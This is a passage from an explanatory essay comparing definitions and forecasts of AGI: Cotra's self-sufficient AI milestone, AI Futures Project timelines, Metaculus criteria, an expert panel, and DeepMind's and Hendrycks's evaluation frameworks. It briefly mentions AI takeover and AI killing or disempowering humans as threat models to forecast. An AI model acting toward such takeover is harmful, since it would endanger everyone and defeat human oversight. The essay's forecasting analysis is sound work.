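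An observer would look for this in economic statistics, which arrive late and reflect more than the effects of AI. It can also be unclear which system counts as transformative. Suppose a model released in 2027 would transform the economy over fifteen years, but a better one released in 2029 does it in two. The milestone falls in 2027 if the definition requires only that a system be capable of causing the transition, and in 2029 if the system must actually cause it.

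Cotra has since proposed a milestone whose definition is much harder to loosen. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she tries to avoid the term "AGI" and suggested watching for "a completely self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

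To meet this milestone, robots would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AI population would need to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, make wafers from it, etch them with lithography machines and build new data centres. Eventually it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

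This milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, because even clever AI would stop running when the power failed if there were no robots in the right places. Cotra regards that as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, and she wants to bring out any real disagreement about this. The milestone is also closely tied to AI takeover, which she wants to forecast, because systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would destroy themselves too.

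Nobody can run the test, so an observer could only look through the supply chain for jobs that people still do and guess whether machines could take them over in an emergency. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd tasks, and no one is sure how replaceable those people are. The phrase is far more vivid than "virtually all cognitive tasks", and readers are much less likely to disagree about what it means, but the exact date the milestone arrives might be just as hard to settle.

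### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, breaks the path to superintelligence into steps. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with an automated coder and ends with superintelligence, and later updates add detail on the steps between.

| Milestone | Definition | What an observer would have to see |
|---|---|---|
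| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's honest choice, or good evidence of what each loss would cost it |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI | The same kind of choice for AI research as a whole |
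| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | Leading experts in field after field losing to AI at their own work |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same result by a wide margin |

Two of these definitions depend on a choice that no company faces. They usefully measure what AI is worth to people who know the work and pay for it, but outsiders can't observe their preference because nobody acts on it.

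The automated coder milestone is also easier to reach than its name suggests. Suppose a company writes 100 units of software a month with engineers and AI together, 30 with AI alone and 25 with engineers alone. It would rather lay off the engineers than give up the AI, so the AI qualifies, even though the layoffs would cut output by 70 per cent. The group summarises the milestone as "full automation of coding", which describes a much bigger achievement.

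Nobody can observe the choice directly, so the group estimates it from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

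Kokotajlo's forecast is sensitive to how useful AI already was in 2026. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. Keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers the same, starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, while starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027, a difference of about twenty months.

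Even people who share a definition and a model can disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland each weighed everything they knew and forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland was equally confident that it would arrive by October 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

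The forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

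Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. Simple extrapolations of current trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The group published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion. METR's estimate is also rough, as METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between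 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He asks "Time until what?" and lists targets that people mix up, from a system with certain capabilities to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He uses "superintelligence" loosely, to include the superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project ranks below superintelligence.

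The choice of milestone has little effect on the date for these forecasters, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher to improve AI so fast that the later milestones soon follow. Someone who thinks automated research will run short of computing power, or that skill at AI research won't carry over to law and medicine, could accept that the superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect it to take decades before AI beats top experts at everything. So how much the definition moves the date depends partly on whether one believes in recursive self-improvement.

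### "Weakly general AI", criterion by criterion

Every question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, must have resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when someone would publicly announce a single system able to do four things, all supposedly easy for a university-educated person.

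The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges hold a typed conversation with it and try to tell it from a human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is actively trying to make the system fail. The result also depends on how skilled the judges are and how long they have.

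The system must do well on Winograd schemas, short sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Winograd schemas were difficult for AI when the question opened in January 2020, but they haven't been for years.

The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. That condition made sense when researchers assembled training data by hand, but developers now train models on much of the internet, including many practice papers. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail because of the limit on training data, which outsiders cannot check.

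Finally, it must learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, from the screen, using ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game, so that a developer can't just combine four separate programs.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that every requirement except the game had reportedly been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) repeats his list, which credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single model to meet all the requirements. A later model can presumably do what earlier ones did, but Mollick's list also leaves out the limit on training data.

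The question was still open in late October 2026. In early September 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 16 April 2027. It slipped to 17 October 2027 by the end of that October and to 23 June 2028 by 20 June 2026, then returned to 3 September 2027 by 26 October 2026. AI didn't get worse between September 2025 and June 2026, so the date more likely slipped because no one has much reason to make a leading model play an old Atari game under these exact rules. As long as nobody does, the forecast date has to move later.

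The range around the October median is more informative, because forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either many of them had not updated their forecasts, or they thought a system had already qualified but no one had formally established it.

Metaculus also has a stricter question, on the first "general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki, it adds a much harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a detailed model Ferrari. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the resolution rules. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, when a developer confidently and credibly states that its system can meet them, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The median forecast was February 2033 in June 2026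 and 8 November 2030 in late October.

Users of the site also expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI that can build a model car. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and different people answered each question. But superintelligence arriving before general AI makes sense if forecasters are predicting when a robot will handle small parts well, and not if "general AI" means what the words suggest.

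Exact criteria can settle whether a milestone has been reached, which people could otherwise argue about for years, but the answer may depend on a detail that nobody cared about, such as a game or a training-data limit. Setting the standard close to 100 per cent doesn't solve this problem. If the milestone is AI that can do 99 per cent of remote jobs, its date depends on the last few jobs, which might still need a person only because the law requires a human signature. Anyone who quotes the Metaculus date as "when AGI arrives" leaves out the detailed criteria that the date depends on.

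### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this by having people judge the outcome. Its panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). The institute also surveys members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel launched in June 2025 and that experts explained their answers in writing, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The same people can answer the same question again later, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied.

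*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how the survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. This definition is much more specific than the one in OpenAI's charter, and the survey also names a judge by asking when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. However, a footnote to the announcement describes the standard differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

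The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would reach this verdict before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates assume that the verdict comes before 2100, so they are earlier than ordinary medians would be. The experts' overall probability by 2050 is about 40 per cent, half of the 80 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065.

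Using the panel as judge guarantees an answer, but people are then forecasting the panel's votes rather than the outcome itself. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match. *Introducing LEAP* reported the result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) rightly objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23 per cent of panellists to call it rapid, would have answered 23 per cent while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute later reworded its report to match the question.

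The 2026 survey also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave an average probability of 35 per cent to the top two levels, which compare AI's impact to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. These levels are close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. The experts' answers on AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because one is an average and the other comes from medians, but many experts seem to think that AI could transform society before most of the panel would agree to call it AGI.

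The panel's AGI and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI are similar milestones. Both cover office work of every kind, and the panel's standard is easier to meet because it compares AI with the top tenth of professionals rather than the very best. Yet the panel's central date is 2050, while the AI Futures Project thinks there may be an even chance before 2028. The panel answered six months before the METR report, and its question requires a product on sale and a majority willing to recognise it, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows down. These differences explain part of the gap but are unlikely to account for two decades. Most of it comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will improve once it does the research itself, which a better definition would not resolve.

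## Why is there no agreed threshold?

Forecasters have written definitions of AGI precise enough for a website or a panel to apply, but none has become standard. One reason is that AI's abilities are so uneven that a system can meet one definition years before another. There is also no scale for AI on which to mark a threshold, and some companies benefit from the lack of one. A more radical explanation is that AGI is not the kind of thing that has a threshold. Uneven abilities made the disagreement urgent, but people could still agree on a threshold if they wanted it for the same purpose. They mostly want it for different purposes.

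### Uneven ability

Jaggedness means that an AI system is better than experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that it has made the differences between definitions of AGI matter more. People used to imagine AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Under that assumption, it hardly mattered whether AGI meant matching people or beating them, at most tasks or at all of them, because a system would pass all these points at roughly the same time.

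When AI's skills are uneven, it can meet different definitions of human level years apart. Suppose intelligence consists of five skills, people score 100 on each, and AI gains ten points a year on every skill. A system that scores 90 on all five will reach the human level on most skills, on average and on every skill after one year. A system that scores 145, 120, 105, 60 and 20 also averages 90, but it already beats people at most skills, will match them on average in a year, and will need eight years to match them at every skill. Three people who each chose one of these definitions when progress looked even would have had no reason to notice that they disagreed.

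People's actual dates for AGI are about as far apart. The novelist Robin Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, puts its arrival in 2020, when OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for those tasks. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who called the leading models of April 2025 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but so unreliable that it often took an expert to tell where they could be trusted. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, answered no in early 2026. He wrote that the models of the time knew more languages than any human but were worse than almost everybody at getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom or running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them.

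Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only read postcodes or spot credit card fraud, all of these ideas were far off, and the term gave listeners a useful sense of the direction of progress. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a clear direction. One listener thinks of OpenAI's o3 model with a web browser, another of AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third of a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

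The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied by analogy that a destination can be real even if its border is unclear. For example, geographers draw the Arctic's edge at the polar circle, at the tree line or by summer temperature, but the North Pole is in the Arctic by all of these definitions. Irving's point is sound, and Toner could accept it, because her complaint is about where AI is now. Its position is more like that of Iceland, which is in the Arctic by some definitions and outside it by others. The analogy also works only for people who have the same kind of AI in mind, and a listener who thinks of a conscious machine has a different kind in mind.

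Jaggedness can't be the whole explanation, because the disagreement is older than the systems. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence about two decades ago. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, their critics largely accepted what the model had done and disputed whether it counted. Jaggedness makes the choice between "most tasks", "the average task" and "every task" matter, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that AI with such uneven ability may already have dangerous capabilities, and asks for careful scientific evaluation of them.

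### No scale to mark the line on

The example of the five skills assumed that a ten-point difference represents the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. Temperature in Celsius does, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Statisticians call this an interval scale. A school test only ranks pupils. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50 per cent better.

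Two popular charts of AI progress show how the choice of scale can make progress look steady or explosive. The research group Epoch AI combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The two measures rank models in much the same order, but the index has risen in a fairly straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis considers these "essentially the same picture" with the vertical axis stretched differently. If each doubling of the time horizon counts as one step, most of the contrast disappears.

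Neither way of scaling the axis is obviously right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. Measured in doublings, the update added about 1.3 to the roughly eight between one minute and Opus 4.5's horizon. In minutes, however, it added 426, more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds very hard to believe. He concedes that the comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and the estimates become very uncertain at that length, but he finds similar oddities between earlier models.

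The index has equal steps only because Epoch chose a formula that creates them. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a set to 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent adds one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. If a straight line replaced this S-shaped curve, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. The scores can't show which is correct. According to Lewis, the paper behind the index found that a straight line, cut off at both ends, fitted the data about as well.

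Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried that researchers design new benchmarks to tell the newest models apart, so the measure changes along with the models. Both charts show AI progress speeding up in 2024, around when developers released "reasoning" models and researchers produced many reasoning benchmarks to test them. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make both lines steeper even if AI progress had not sped up. He calls this evidence "far from conclusive" because it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

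These problems affect claims about speed and distance more than they affect thresholds. A threshold only requires results to be ranked, so a driving examiner can fail people without knowing whether one candidate is twice as good as another. But some definitions also need a scale with equal steps. Todd gives the AI Futures Project's fuller definition of superintelligence, which requires the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Suppose the median professional finishes a task in 100 minutes and the best human in 10. If the gap is measured in minutes, the system must be 180 minutes faster than the best human, which is impossible because the best human takes only 10. If it is measured as a ratio, the best human is ten times as fast as the median professional, so the system must be a hundred times as fast as the best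 human and finish in six seconds.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence "relative to people" face the same difficulty. Prediction error, on which perplexity is based, has real units. But as Lewis points out, halving it doesn't necessarily make a model twice as capable, just as a person who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

Lewis finds some hope in the history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagreed slightly, until scientists developed a proper scale by moving back and forth between theory and measurement. But thermometer makers could check their instruments against freezing and boiling water, and AI has very few such fixed points. People could use the freezing of water as a threshold long before anyone had a theory of temperature, because everybody could see it happen. AGI has no comparable event, and that may be a bigger obstacle than the lack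 of a scale.

### Who gains from a loose term

A company that hasn't defined AGI can tell investors it is close and regulators that it is far off. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that AGI's purpose is also vague, which lets supporters promise abundance, faster growth and new science all at once.

Sam Altman's statements are the usual evidence. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). On 20 January he told excited followers that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month (Fortune, 2025). By August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Later, in a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he conceded that "we never defined that" and suggested agreeing that AGI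 had gone "whooshing by". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman that dropping the term was a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models.

These statements show that the term is flexible, but they don't reveal Altman's motives. Someone can know how to build something without having built it. The August remark came days after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, so it may have been a retreat from hype. It also fitted a view that OpenAI had published in March 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes OpenAI's statement that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

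Reports that precision could have worked against OpenAI's interests are better evidence. Goldman cites a Wired story about a debate inside the company over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time, such a declaration would have restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology. That contract can't have been the only motive, though. In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause. If the clause alone had kept the definition loose, OpenAI could have tightened it then. Yet when its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, he left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"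 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition or test in his statement.

Companies have other incentives too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that companies' valuations, revenue and ability to hire may all depend partly on their promises of AGI.

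A loose term can serve these interests even if nobody intends it to. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words that combine a rich everyday meaning with a narrow technical one. "Hallucination", for example, suggests a mind that sees things, but a researcher can explain that it only means a false output. The paper calls such use strategic when its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not the speaker means to mislead. AGI fits the pattern imperfectly because it has no single technical meaning, but a speaker can fall back on whichever published definition is easiest to defend. The idea is also hard to disprove, since sincere and cynical speakers could make the same public statements.

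Doubters can also move the threshold. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that "AI is anything that has not been done yet". Altman complains in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* that many people would have accepted GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI ten years earlier. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance so that machines never crossed it, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it.

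Companies also have a legitimate reason to avoid a precise target, because developers will train for whatever test defines success. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that for a company to award itself an AGI milestone would be "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no stake in either company's contract, also worry that developers will raise the scores without making the systems more useful. An episode from January 2025 supports them. Altman noted in an interview, reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, that the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark had promised to treat 85 per cent as a pass and that OpenAI's system had scored 87.5. He was also telling people that month that OpenAI had not built AGI, so passing the benchmark had not settled the question.

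But this argument applies only to publishing the questions. The standard can still be fixed in advance, just as a school can announce that 60 per cent is a pass and keep the exam paper secret until the day.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI has no threshold worth finding. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither from AGI. If a company announced it, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently the next day.

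There is an objection to each way of defining advanced AI. A definition by effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describes what happens in the world rather than the system itself. However clever an AI is, it can't outperform a medical researcher if people refuse to let it run large experiments on patients. A definition by inner workings, such as whether the system truly understands or plans as people do, depends on something very hard to observe, and developers keep finding ways to pass the behavioural tests used in its place, including the Turing test. A definition by test results has a similar problem, because developers can train systems to do well on the chosen tests.

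Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Proving a theorem is a capability. Amodei's description of powerful AI also includes ordering materials and directing people, which depend on the access people give the system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if people keep control of that access, no level of capability marks the point at which humans lose control.

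Much of this depends on their claim that AI, like electricity, will take decades to spread. They make an exception for AI that could improve itself without limit, which might have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. This exception looks more important than it did when they wrote in May 2025, because METR now estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. But it is a reason to set a threshold for AI research automation rather than for AGI. As they point out, a system could count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or could be close to it without counting as AGI.

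*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor really expect a world without AGI. In an interview, Narayanan foresaw AI systems that chief executives could consult on most of their big decisions. The reply argues that such a system would be AGI, or very nearly, even if people only let it give advice.

Todd offers a better reason to keep the term. He thinks something changes at the human level, though Ben Goertzel calls that point arbitrary. AI with a narrower range than a person's is a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. It could carry out research, including research on AI, which could produce explosive growth or disempower humans. Neither was a prospect with electricity. Jaggedness weakens the argument, because a system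 might automate research while still failing at most other jobs. Todd accepts this and suggests tracking specific milestones, such as automated coding, automated science and AI that makes its own chips.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among researchers who want different things. They also describe a "generality debt", which a team incurs when it sets out to build something general and puts off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve. The decision gets harder the longer the team waits. The paper counts eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on tasks absent from training. Choosing among them is partly a choice about values, since a definition based on economic value, for instance,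 gives little weight to looking after a sick parent at home.

They consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better, as researchers at Google DeepMind did with a scale of levels. They admit they can't rule out that this would work, but answer that a single goal would still crowd out other worthwhile ones, and that the word has too many utopian and dystopian associations for careful use. These are reasons to choose other goals, but they don't show that AGI is impossible to define.

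Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" has several marks of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. The word expresses approval, covers many different things and is open to revision when new cases appear, so people keep disputing its proper use, and further test results won't settle the dispute. But people dispute the meaning of privacy in the same way, and European law still gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Lawmakers could set that limit because they had a definite purpose and the authority to choose a number. Nobody has had that authority over the meaning of AGI, and people use the term for many purposes.

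### What a vague term can still do

Many useful words are vague, including Toner's examples of love, justice and freedom. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The list was too imprecise to determine whether his prediction had come true, but readers could see from it what breadth of ability he had in mind. "AGI-pilled", slang for people who think very capable AI is coming soon and will matter enormously, works well because no one needs to know exactly who qualifies.

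Using a familiar word can also help to warn the public. Todd worries that if people say AGI is already here, others will see that life is much the same and conclude that it was never a big deal. He notes that hardly anyone searches the web for the more careful alternatives, which is a reason to keep using "AGI" with the public. By his figures, though, only about one person in ten knows what the letters stand for.

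Toner thinks people mostly use the term "AGI" either to predict that everything will be different after a certain point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first purpose, she recommends naming the point and the reason, as Cotra does with self-sufficient AI. For the second, "far more capable than what we have today" works well. So does "superintelligence", which is as fuzzy as "AGI" but still far enough from present systems to show a direction. The word may not serve this purpose for long. One reader replied to Toner that odd and misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each used the word differently.

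## Can general ability be tested against a stated standard?

People have written standards for general ability and measured AI systems against them, even though there is no agreed threshold. Google DeepMind has proposed grading AI by the percentage of people it outperforms, and another group has scored AI systems on ten components of human intelligence. A set of games without instructions tests whether a system can learn something new. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a much simpler measure, how well a model predicts text.

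### DeepMind's grid of levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single cutoff for AGI with a grid. The rows grade performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns grade generality, or the range of tasks on which it does that well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare this approach to the standard levels for self-driving cars.

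| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scheme has only two columns, narrow and general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is rated Virtuoso in the narrow column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the leading chatbots of about 2024 had reached only the lowest general level, Emerging AGI.

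The word "skilled" makes the standard much harder to meet. A system could write Portuguese better than 90 per cent of the world's adults and still write it badly, since most of them don't know any Portuguese. To be an Expert, it has to write Portuguese better than 90 per cent of the people who can write the language.

A system's level depends on both the percentile it must reach and the number of tasks on which it must reach it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the Competent level as the 50th percentile "across most tasks". A system might beat 95 per cent of skilled adults at six tasks out of ten and only 40 per cent of them at the other four. That system is an Expert if "most" means more than half. If "most" means nine in ten, it drops two levels, to below Competent, because its ninth-best result is at the 40th percentile.

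Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to using only two columns, because a system that can do fifty kinds of office work and one that can do five thousand might both count as general. They propose five degrees of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify such systems.

DeepMind grades autonomy separately, so a system that needs constant supervision can still be rated Expert. Aguilera Briones rates the framework highly for being explicit about this, but finds that nobody has fully specified how to turn test results into levels. There is also no set procedure for revising the levels, and the choice of benchmarks remains tied to DeepMind, which builds AI systems.

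### Ten faculties and a sample of people

In March 2026 DeepMind supplied much of the missing procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use several of these at once.

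Researchers would give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Developers must not have seen the tasks, and an independent party must check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the researchers would calculate the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten entries, each with a margin of uncertainty, and no overall score.

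The people in the sample would be adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. For specialised work, they set a much lower bar than the skilled adults of 2023. If one adult in 200 can read a chest X-ray, a system could beat 99 per cent of the sample at it and still be worse than every radiologist. The new sample is a better comparison for faculties everybody uses, such as attention, than for professional skills.

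Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't say which of these would be AGI, and they want even the third to be scrutinised further.

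Most of the people whose scores set the medians would not meet the middle profile, because it requires being above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage this. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties it would be about one in eleven.

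So far the profiles are only illustrations of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks can't produce a profile of a real system, because many are public and they leave large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) reports that DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle have offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five most neglected faculties.

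### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and his co-authors scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which mental test results tend to rise and fall together. The paper has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

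| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into smaller parts. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth two points each. One of the common-sense questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Long-term memory storage covers learning and remembering new information, such as the gist of a story or a user's earlier correction. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, although GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics.

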